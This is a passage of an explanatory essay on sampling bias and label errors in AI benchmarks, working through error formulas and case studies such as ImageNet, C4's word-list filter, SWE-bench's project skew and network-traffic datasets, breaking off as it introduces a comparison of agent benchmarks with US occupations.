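# Sampling Bias in Benchmark Datasets: Checking Coverage and Label Authenticity Domain by Domain

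## What a benchmark score claims and how a skewed sample changes it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers that people use to score and compare models. The items may be exam questions, photographs to sort into categories, or bugs to fix in real software. The score is usually an average, so a model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%. People first used benchmarks to choose between computers. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) traces AI benchmarks to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid for a shared speech recognition test that let researchers measure small improvements as they made them.

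*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer. Readers care about the score mainly because they take it to hold for other problems too, and the difficulty lies in that generalization.

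A good deal rests on it. AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and their customers choose tools by the same scores, as Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work, or had decided against using them, and found that a low score could stop a deployment while a high score did not secure one. The academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress; people in product and policy jobs often found them too thin for a real decision. (All 19 worked in the United States, and some came in on the recommendation of others, so the split is suggestive at best.)

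European law also relies on benchmarks. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Article 51 lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for deciding whether a model's capabilities put it in that class. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page says such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre that does not state the Commission's position, proposes combining scores on several benchmarks, four in its worked illustration, into one weighted number and comparing it with a reference model's number. A legal classification would then depend on which questions those test sets contain.

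### From the target population to the score

The target population is all the cases that a benchmark score should describe. For computer vision, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) define it in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* as every image that anyone could pass to the model for a given task. If there are N such images, and p_i is 1 when the model gets image i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the true accuracy is the sum of all the p_i divided by N. They allow a weighted average when some images come up more often or some failures matter more. Testers have to use a sample because the population is too large to test in full. By one very conservative estimate that the paper cites, a camera could capture at least 10^400 different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.

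Several steps separate the population from the score, as a slightly extended example from the same paper shows. Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure how well a program reads X-rays in all the hospitals of a region. Its builders have access to one hospital's archive, which is the reachable source. They take 2,000 images from it, and these are the collected items. Somebody then attaches a diagnosis to each image. The diagnosis is the label, the recorded correct answer for an item. In a coding benchmark, the label is the set of tests a solution must pass. The score comes from comparing the program's answers with the labels.

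Each step can leave out some cases. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in one year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's images, as long as the images do not change much from year to year. Using them to represent the whole region also requires assuming that X-rays at the other hospitals look the same and occur in the same mixture. Images from a clinic outside the archive cannot enter the benchmark, however many images the builders take from the archive.

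*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two readings of a single score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy may not be what a buyer wants to know, because it covers questions like those in the archive, and the region's X-rays may differ from those.

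### Random error and sampling bias

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, lists biased dataset creation and the failure to tell signal from noise as separate faults of benchmarking practice. These faults call for different remedies.

Noise first. Suppose that the builders drew every item at random from the target population. The score would still miss the true accuracy by a little, because another draw would have brought other items. Statisticians call this random error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as random draws from a large, unseen "super-population", and estimates the standard error, roughly the typical size of the miss, as

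SE = √( S(1 − S) / n )

where S is the score as a fraction, n is the number of items, and each answer counts as simply right or wrong. For a model that scores 80%, this comes to 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a Python programming test. On a test of 2,500 items it is 0.8 points, and on one of 5,000 it is 0.6. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score catches the true value about 95 times in 100, which gives about 6 points each way for HumanEval and about 1 point for the largest test. To halve the error one needs four times as many items.

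A large item count can make a score look more precise than it is. The 2,500 items in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this grouping in real results, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

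This arithmetic assumes a random sample, which benchmark builders seldom draw. Sampling bias occurs when the collection method gives some cases in the target population a better chance of inclusion than others. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, use bias in its older scientific sense of systematic error, and note that a larger sample does not reduce it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems are written with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME problems would not predict how a model handles large numbers, and adding another thousand AIME problems would not fix that.

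A large sample can still give the wrong answer if it is skewed, as the 1936 US presidential election showed. The American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal replies and forecast that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt. It had sent its forms to its own readers and to people on lists of car owners and telephone users, who were richer than the electorate as a whole and more likely to vote Republican. Roosevelt won by a wide margin. George Gallup's organisation had correctly predicted his win from a sample of about 50,000 people.

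Goldman and Tsotsos take a formula from survey statistics that shows why size helps so little:

expected squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here n is the sample size, N the population size, and σ² the variance of the model's correctness across the population, which is at most 1/4. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a case got into the sample and whether the model gets it right. Under simple random sampling ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so the N − 1 cancels and, for a large population, leaves the ordinary σ²/n. But if the collection favours easy cases even slightly, ρ no longer shrinks as the population grows, and the factor N − 1 stays in the formula. With ρ at 0.1, which social scientists would call small, a sample of half the population is only as accurate as a random sample of 100. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which 250,000 people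 chosen non-randomly gave an estimate about as accurate as 10 chosen at random.

From this they conclude that there is little statistical basis for judging vision models on held-out test images, at least where someone must prove a very low failure rate. I would not go quite that far, and the conclusion does not follow from the maths.

That goes further than the mathematics requires. Their general bound on the error, the one that does not fall as n grows, assumes the worst case, in which ρ is as large as possible. A tester who knows nothing about how the items were collected therefore cannot guarantee that the error is small, but the bound does not show that any particular benchmark is far off. A more serious problem, which they also point out, is that nobody can estimate ρ from the collected items alone. The evidence has to come from outside the benchmark, either from knowledge of how the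 builders gathered the items or from a better sample to compare them with.

### Coverage, and what the wrong proportions do to a score

Auditors can rarely work with ρ directly, but they can divide a benchmark into domains (subjects, places, groups, sources or types of task) and check each one. Coverage means how fully a benchmark represents the domains of its target population, and in what proportions. Test designers call much the same thing content validity. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the hypothetical example of a benchmark of "coding ability" that contains only the completion of Python functions, with no debugging, system design or code review. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching more than 20 benchmarks for items relevant to a given use, describes users who go through a broad test suite and find few items that bear on the ability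 they care about. Auditors can't measure coverage without knowing what the builders meant to cover, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, recommends that builders write down the scope and boundaries of the concept.

The effect of wrong proportions takes one line of algebra. Let w_d be the share of the benchmark's items that belong to domain d, and a_d the model's accuracy in that domain. The score is

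S = Σ w_d × a_d

summed over all domains. If p_d is the domain's true share of the target population, the score that the reader wanted is Σ p_d × a_d, and the error from skew is the difference between the two:

error = Σ (w_d − p_d) × a_d

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so skewed shares cause an error only if the model's accuracy varies from domain to domain.

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to answer its staff's questions, of which 20% are about programming, 40% about law and 40% about management. The firm consults a benchmark in which 80% of the items are about programming.

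| | Programming | Law | Management | Score on the benchmark | Score on the firm's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark items (w_d) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| True share (p_d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| Accuracy of model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Model A's benchmark score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82, against 0.78 for model B. On the firm's own mixture, A gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.58 and B gets 0.72. The skew adds 24 points to A and 6 to B, which reverses the ranking. If it had added the same amount to both, the scores would be wrong but the firm would still buy the right model. With these accuracies and equal shares of law and management, the two models tie when programming makes up two thirds of the questions. Above that share, A is the better choice, so a software company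 might be right to buy it.

Adding items in the same proportions shrinks the standard error of the gap between A and B but leaves A's expected lead at 4 points. With 100 items, the standard error is about 5.6 points (Miller's formula for two separate scores, the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors), so the lead is well within the noise and a careful buyer would ignore it. With 10,000 items, the standard error is about 0.56 points and the lead is about seven times as large. The lead is then significant by any test, but A is still the wrong model for this firm.

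It is unclear how often real rankings flip like this. Hobbhahn and colleagues regard benchmark results as robust because models' relative rankings tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, and they cite an analysis in which three components explained 97% of the variation in models' capabilities. If a single general ability determined accuracy in every domain, A would beat B in both law and programming, and no choice of shares could reverse their order. A reversal requires each model to lead in at least one domain, which probably happens most often between models of similar general ability, and a buyer is likely to be choosing between such models. Even when the rankings hold, the scores can be far from accurate, which matters to anyone who has to meet a fixed threshold.

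An auditor who knows the true shares can use them to recompute the score, a correction known as reweighting. This assumes that the benchmark's law items resemble the law questions that the firm's staff ask. If the items all came from one bar exam, the sampling bias remains within the domain, and reweighting does not reveal it. Reweighting also cannot account for a domain with no items, because a_d is unknown.

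An average score can mislead even when the sample has the correct proportions. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a population in which 99% of people belong to one group and 1% to another, and a model with a 1% error rate. The model might be perfect for the first group and wrong about every member of the second, and it would still score 99% on a benchmark with the right mixture.

### Label authenticity

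The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are true. Label authenticity means whether the recorded label is true of the item, as shown by evidence independent of the benchmark. For a medical question, the evidence might be a clinical guideline or the answer of a specialist who has not seen the recorded answer. For a photograph labeled "AI-generated", it might be a record of where the file came from. Faulty labels are less obvious in coding benchmarks, where a test can run without errors but fail sound solutions because it checks for something the task never mentioned. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose such hidden requirements.

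The word "authenticity" has another, unrelated meaning in research on generative models, which produce artificial images or records. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2021) proposes an authenticity score, the share of a model's generated samples that are new rather than copied, exactly or with a little noise, from its training data. If nine of ten artificial patient records are new and one is a near-copy of a real patient's, authenticity is 0.9. The score matters for privacy, but it doesn't measure whether labels are correct, since a new record can still carry a false diagnosis.

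Faulty labels move a score in a way that is almost as simple as skew. Let r be the share of items with faulty labels, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which its answers match the faulty labels. Then

S = (1 − r) × a + r × m

If a tenth of the labels are false and a model is right on 90% of the correctly labeled items, it scores 81% if it never matches a false label and 83% if it matches a fifth of them. A model that always gives the true answer can score at most 1 − r, where r is the share of false labels, or 90% here. For models close to that ceiling, the remaining gap to 100% comes more from false labels than from the models' own errors.

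The rate m should be low for a model that knows its subject, but it can be high for one whose training data included the benchmark's answers, including the wrong ones. With r = 0.1, a model with a = 0.90 and m = 0 scores 0.81, while a model with a = 0.85 and m = 0.6 scores 0.825, so the worse model ranks higher. Without knowing m, one also cannot work out a from the score. At the same r, a model that scores 0.83 could have an accuracy on the sound items anywhere from 81% to 92%.

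The two formulas fit together, because r and m, like accuracy, can differ between domains. Writing r_d and m_d for their values in domain d,

S = Σ w_d × [ (1 − r_d) × a_d + r_d × m_d ]

Domain-specific skew is a fault of coverage or labelling that is concentrated in some domains and hidden by the overall average. For example, if 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the rate could be 4% in every subject, or it could be 40% in a subject with a tenth of the items and zero in the rest. In the second case, a model that always gives the true answer would score 60% in that subject and 100% in the others.

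## Finding out how the test items were collected

An audit by domain needs a list of domains. The collection history is a better source for that list than the benchmark's own categories, which leave out any subject the builders missed. For example, anyone who learns that a set of photographs came from one photo-sharing site, through English search words, can guess what is missing before counting the pictures.

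The auditor should first define the target population in a sentence that a stranger could apply to any case and answer yes or no. "Bug reports that users file this year against Python projects, public or private" is specific enough, unlike "real-world coding", and it names properties (language, date, ownership) to compare with the items. The auditor often needs two such sentences, one for the population the builders claimed to cover in their paper and one for the wider population assumed by the person now relying on the score. Each sentence should also specify the unit. In the network-traffic benchmarks described below, a test item is one connection, but people want to recognise visits to websites, each of which opens many connections. This mismatch causes much of the trouble with those benchmarks.

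Then the auditor reconstructs the steps between the population and the finished set. Typically, a query retrieves candidates from a source, such as an archive or a website, automatic filters drop some, annotators accept or reject the rest, and some of the accepted items are assigned to the test split. For each step, it helps to record the rule and the number of items before and after it, by domain if possible. A filter that removes 8% of all items can remove 42% of one group, as a word list did in one of the cases below.

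### Documents to look for, and what to do without them

The most useful documents are usually the paper's appendix, the collection code, the list of search terms, the annotators' instructions and, if the builders released them, the annotators' votes and the rejected items. Metadata for each item is nearly as good, because an auditor can use web addresses or dates to count domains without relying on anyone's description. About seven in ten benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues described some metadata, such as topic or difficulty.

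Good records can make a skew obvious. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reviews the documentation of TIMIT, a speech recognition set from the late 1980s. TIMIT contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Of the speakers, 70% were men, 578 were white and 26 were Black, and most worked for Texas Instruments (the "TI" in TIMIT). The documentation therefore describes a convenience sample.

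The same chapter covers MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose construction records were lost. It was built from older NIST data, in which the training digits came from 2,000 census employees and the test digits from 500 high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups, then scaled and centred the digits, but the exact procedure was later lost. About twenty years later, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou recovered it by matching MNIST's images to the NIST originals. They also identified 50,000 test digits that had fallen out of use. An auditor can match test items to their source in the same way if the source survives, for instance by searching published exams for a benchmark's questions.

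Proxies give weaker evidence of how items were collected. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated when and where the pages in a large web collection originated. They dated each page by the day the Internet Archive first indexed it and placed it by the location of its server. By server location, 51.3% of the pages came from the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Some of that gap must be an artefact because, as the researchers warn, a Nigerian author may well publish on an American server.

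An auditor can also rebuild a benchmark from its published procedure, changing one step, and see whether the result looks the same. If no method shows how a step was done, the auditor should record it as "unknown" rather than "random", which people tend to assume when a paper doesn't describe the step.

### Image search with English category words

ImageNet is a collection of photographs grouped by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. People who quote an ImageNet score nearly always mean the 2012 edition of its yearly contest, which has 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they made the contest's dataset in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

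For each category, the builders sent its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Because an engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, they also used longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The translations widened the search only for concepts already in WordNet, an English dictionary, so anything without a WordNet noun had no query in any language.

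Collecting the test items also involved choosing categories. In 2010 the builders drew them at random from ImageNet's categories at the time and removed obscure ones by hand. The next year, when the contest added the task of locating objects, 321 categories changed. For example, the builders dropped "New Zealand beach" because nobody can draw a box around it. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. About 120 of the 1,000 categories are now dogs, while only three, according to *Datasets*, are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Since every category has 50 validation images, dogs make up about 12% of the score, regardless of how many of the photographs a user wants to sort show dogs.

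Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidate pictures. They saw the candidates with the category's definition and, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, only had to confirm that the object was there. The builders asked them to accept cluttered and partly hidden objects, but included a picture only if a convincing majority of the workers who saw it voted yes.

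Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet without having people choose the images by looking at them. They searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, for captions that contained a category's name and were close in meaning to its definition. This gave 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's categories, and models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on them than on ImageNet. Weighting each category by its frequency in LAION, instead of equally as ImageNet does, lowered scores by another 5 to 10 points.

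Their explanation is that a caption carries much less information than an image, so selecting by caption can favour a pose or background only if the caption reveals it, whereas a person who sees the image can reject whatever seems untypical. In almost two thirds of the categories, the images in the set rebuilt from captions do resemble one another less than the original images do. ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set, provides another check because its versions differ in the share of workers who accepted each picture. The versions with lower acceptance rates look more like the set rebuilt from captions.

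The LAION version is not a true sample of the world's pictures, because LAION's makers had already dropped images that a model called CLIP judged a poor match for their captions. The drop in accuracy might also mean that the new images are harder, though CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two sets. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge, however, that CLIP may have an advantage on images that it helped to choose. It seems safe to conclude that ImageNet favours things with an English noun, seen in a typical view. The next section covers a separate skew, in the photographs' countries of origin.

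### Web pages cleaned by word lists

A benchmark builder who takes test passages from a web collection gets only the text that someone else's filters left in. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which is a training corpus, but any test set drawn from it will be missing the same material.

C4 began as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software kept only the pages it classified as English with at least 99% probability. Other rules dropped very short pages, placeholder text, and lines without final punctuation. These steps cut 1.1 billion documents to 395 million. The last filter removed every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which left 365 million. People had first compiled that list to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

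The word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, which fell from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. The discarded documents must have averaged around 1,400 tokens, against 430 for those kept. This difference is expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one. The filter's bias against long documents was almost certainly unintended.

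Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content. Other groups dealt with science and medicine, or with law and politics. The word list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Using a model that predicts a text's dialect, they also found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

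These removal rates are bad, and they are what people remember, but they don't explain why C4 has so little African American English. After the word list was applied, 0.07% of its documents were in that dialect. The removal rates imply that the share beforehand was only about 0.11%, so most of the shortfall must have another source. That may be what Common Crawl collected, the language filter, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may misclassify ordinary web pages. An audit of the word list alone would have missed these possible causes.

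Dodge and colleagues advised against word lists altogether, and asked builders to document what they exclude as carefully as what they include. Three later collections moved the block from the words on a page to the address of the site:

- *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, plus a score for suspicious words in the address itself.
- *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) relies on a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses, from a collection that schools use to control internet access. The list also covers sites that host users' own posts, including several social networks.
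- *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks a whole site once the share of its pages with forbidden expressions passes a small threshold. Its builders set the thresholds strictly and accepted that many harmless sites would go.

Blocking whole sites gives a news report about same-sex marriage a better chance of getting through, but it also removes everything on the blocked sites. When one of them is a social network, the dataset loses informal writing, which probably contained much of the dialect. Some sites are blocked for reasons unrelated to harm. RefinedWeb leaves out Wikipedia and the arXiv preprint server because its builders expected users to add them from elsewhere, so test passages sampled from it will include none from those sites.

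### Posts that a keyword search turned up

Benchmark builders can also use word lists to choose which items to include. Abusive posts are a small minority on any social network, so a random sample containing a few thousand of them would be very large and expensive to label. Builders of abuse-detection benchmarks have often searched instead for words they expected abusive posts to contain, and labelled the results.

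Suppose a dataset builder collects posts for an abuse classifier by searching for a few slurs and the name of a female television weather presenter who has been drawing insults that month. Many of the sexist posts found will be about her, so the word "forecast" will be correlated with the sexist label in this dataset. Suppose also that three accounts wrote 600 of the 1,000 abusive posts. If the builder then splits the posts at random, about 60% of the abusive posts in the test data will come from accounts that also appear in the training data.

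A classifier can score well on such a set by learning the topic or the writing habits of three people, and may then miss abuse on other topics or by other authors. The builder can reduce this problem by capping the number of posts per author and keeping each author's posts on one side of the train-test split. Neither step adds the abuse that the search missed. As Dodge and colleagues note, writing can be hateful without containing any "bad" word, for instance through innuendo, and how offensive a slur is depends partly on who uses it.

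An auditor can learn most of how the test items were collected from two counts. The first identifies the words most strongly associated with each label, so the auditor can check whether they relate to its meaning. The second is the number of items from each author. Neither count requires the dataset builders' list of search terms, though the list makes the first quicker to interpret.

### Software projects that were convenient to use

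In SWE-bench, a model receives the code of a real software project and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The model must change the code to resolve the issue, and the change counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code.

The SWE-bench appendix begins with the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, on the grounds that popular projects tend to have better documentation and tests. Its counts start with only 12 projects, so an auditor would want to ask what happened to the others. The builders collected every pull request (a proposed code change) from those 12 and kept the ones that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and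 kept the task only if everything installed and at least one test went from failing to passing.

A later team reviewed some of the tasks with the help of 93 software developers and published 500 clear ones as SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the counts at each step for the four largest suppliers of pull requests. The first three columns come from Jimenez and colleagues, and the Verified counts come from *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study that strengthens the benchmark's tests.

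| Project | Pull requests | Accepted, with issue and tests | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 (18%) | 2,880 (25%) | 850 (37%) | 231 (46%) |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 (18%) | 1,057 (9%) | 184 (8%) | 34 (7%) |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 (16%) | 1,169 (10%) | 229 (10%) | 32 (6%) |
| SymPy | 11,928 (13%) | 1,897 (17%) | 386 (17%) | 75 (15%) |
| Eight others | 32,593 (35%) | 4,404 (39%) | 645 (28%) | 128 (26%) |
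| All | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 500 |

Django, a framework for building websites, and Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, started with about the same number of pull requests, but Django had more than four times as many tasks after the automatic steps. The rules don't mention Django, but its share grew at each step. The requirement for a linked issue and a changed test kept 17% of Django's pull requests and 6% of Matplotlib's. The test runs then kept 30% and 17% of the remainder. The most likely reason is that Django's contributors link issues and write tests in the way the rules expect, though we can't confirm this from the counts alone. Losing Matplotlib tasks also leaves the benchmark with fewer tasks that involve images, because 32% of Matplotlib's issues include an image, compared with 2% across the benchmark.

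The collection rules also affect what kinds of tasks the benchmark contains. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes and that annotators expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% within an hour. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They attribute the tasks' small size to the filters: accepted changes that come with their own tests tend to be small, isolated repairs, and human reviewers then removed issues with a vague scope. Whoever runs the benchmark may also exclude tasks. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the test. Those tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less.

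The concentration on a few projects is heavy, but it is unclear whether it distorts scores. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents a newer set of the same kind of task, of which 1,103 come from projects outside SWE-bench. The best combination of model and software tools solved 22.96% of the tasks from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89% of the rest, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The paper takes this as evidence that coding agents have become fitted to SWE-bench's projects. But only about 216 tasks came from SWE-bench's projects, so the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points and is only weak evidence for that idea.

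There is better evidence that the type of task matters. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) made three new kinds of exercise from Django's code: writing a missing method, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They then tested models that other groups had trained further on SWE-bench-style tasks. The extra training brought limited or no gains on these exercises, even though Django supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The models were open, had at most 32 billion parameters and worked without an agent's tools, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. Still, it suggests that a benchmark built only from bug reports would be narrow even if it covered a hundred projects.

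Later benchmarks draw on a wider range of code. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SWE-bench-Live with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects and SWEE-Bench with 885 tasks from 366 projects. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro, whose 1,865 tasks come partly from commercial code.

### One rule that both selects and labels

A benchmark is hardest to audit when the same rule selects the items and labels them. Any case the rule cannot recognise is left out of the dataset, so checking for wrong labels won't reveal it.

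Research on encrypted network traffic is a clear example of this problem. The task is to tell from the pattern of encrypted data which website or app it belongs to. When a browser opens a connection, it usually sends the server's name unencrypted, in a field called SNI (server name indication). A dataset builder can keep the connections whose name matches a website on the list and label them with that website. But a visit to a website also opens connections to other servers, for instance to fetch images or count visitors, and this rule leaves them out even though they are part of the visit.

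In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited 13 public datasets in this field. They could not tell from the public files what a name-matching rule had excluded, so they recorded their own visits to 61 websites and used the browser's logs to tie each of the 36,143 connections to the visit that caused it. The rule would have kept 13.58% of these connections, and 38 of the 61 websites would have lost more than half of theirs.

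They then trained a standard classifier, XGBoost, on three selections of connections and tested each version twice. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each website so that small sites count as much as large ones.

| Training connections | Tested on those that match the rule | Tested on all connections |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that match the rule | 82.05% | 39.18% |
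| A random selection of the same size | 56.11% | 54.75% |
| All | 77.99% | 72.66% |

Training on rule-matching data would look like the best method on a benchmark that used the rule, but it is the worst of the three on the task people care about. The random selection shows that the small amount of training data does not explain this. Huang and Yang do not claim that other datasets would show losses of the same size, and two other classifiers lost less (13 and 15 points, against 43), partly because they started from lower scores.

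Some dataset builders avoid the rule by keeping every connection and labeling it with the app that was running at the time. This improves coverage but mislabels background traffic from other programs. Huang and Yang imitated a version of this on the MIRAGE dataset, which has reliable labels for 47 apps, by giving each connection the label of the most common app in its recording. Only 4.54% of the labels changed, but 23 of the 47 apps disappeared from the training labels. A simple classifier's ordinary accuracy rose from 25% to 30%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 26% to 15%.

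Milder forms of this pattern exist elsewhere. ImageNet's search word was also the label that workers had to confirm. SWE-bench includes a task only if it has tests that can serve as its label, so bugs that are awkward to test are missing. Failure screens, which keep only the items that chosen models get wrong, use the recorded answer to select items and so tend to collect items whose recorded answer is wrong. In all these cases the auditor needs evidence of what belongs in the set that does not depend on the selection rule, and released files often lack it. In one of the traffic datasets, Huang and Yang could recover the server name behind the label for only 4.98% of the connections.

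### How common convenience is, and when a narrow source will do

Convenience sampling means taking the cases that are easiest to reach. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and gave two different figures for how many used it. According to one passage, 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which makes 39.3%. A later passage gives 27.0% as the total, which fits how the paper reports other methods, where the larger figure includes the smaller.

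Random sampling was rarer: it was used in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%. Selection by a fixed rule, which includes keyword searches and SWE-bench's filters, was used in 46.2%. These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Only 46 of the papers were read by two reviewers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review is also something of a convenience sample, since its papers all came from six leading conferences and it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

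Collecting test items from convenient sources can be justified because it takes less work and the material has often already been checked. SWE-bench required a working installation for each release of each project, set up by hand, which is feasible for 12 projects but daunting for thousands. The maintainers of a popular project had reviewed and accepted every change that became a SWE-bench task, and Brand and Denain count this among their reasons for trusting the tasks. A random sample of all the code on GitHub would include abandoned projects with no tests, and nobody could score the answers for those.

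Shared, easy datasets also let people compare results. According to the machine learning researcher Pat Langley, the UCI repository, a collection of small datasets that a doctoral student started in the 1980s, spread quickly because it was easy to use and let researchers compare their results with earlier ones. A perfectly representative benchmark that only one laboratory could afford to run would not have allowed such comparisons. On cost, however, Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-drawn sample can be more valid than a large convenience sample and cheaper to run.

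A benchmark can legitimately draw its items from a narrow source if it claims no more than that source covers. Huang and Yang accept name matching for a benchmark that says it covers connections identifiable by server name, and object only when people read the score as a measure of recognizing whole visits. Similarly, Brand and Denain think a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves. The problem arises when a leaderboard labels that score "coding", which is a much broader claim.

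A filter can also be right for one population and wrong for another. Many programs send the same routine messages to find other machines on a network. Dropping these messages is reasonable if the task is to identify apps, since they give almost no clue about which app is running. But attackers can abuse them, so a benchmark for detecting attacks has to keep them. In the ISCXVPN dataset, a filter of this kind removed 82% of the connections and raised the best balanced accuracy that any classifier could reach from 62% to 84%. Scores from before and after the filter are for different tasks, even though the dataset's name is the same.

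A narrow source also does little harm when models do about equally well inside and outside it, because a skewed mix of domains causes an error only where accuracy differs between domains. Builders cannot know in advance whether accuracy will be similar, and it can diverge once developers train for the benchmark. Anyone who relies on this similarity has to test models on at least a few cases from outside the source.

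## Measuring coverage against the cases the score should describe

A benchmark's collection history suggests which cases are missing, but measuring the gap requires a comparison with outside data. The auditor usually starts by choosing a reference population to stand in for the target population. This is a body of real cases whose proportions have already been counted, such as a census or a company's support tickets. The auditor then chooses categories, assigns each benchmark item to one or more of them, checks a sample of the assignments by hand, and compares each category's share of the benchmark with its share of the reference population. Every step before the comparison requires judgement, and careless choices can make a narrow benchmark look broad.

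### Sorting agent benchmarks by occupation

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. An agent is a system that takes one action after another in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, until it finishes a task.

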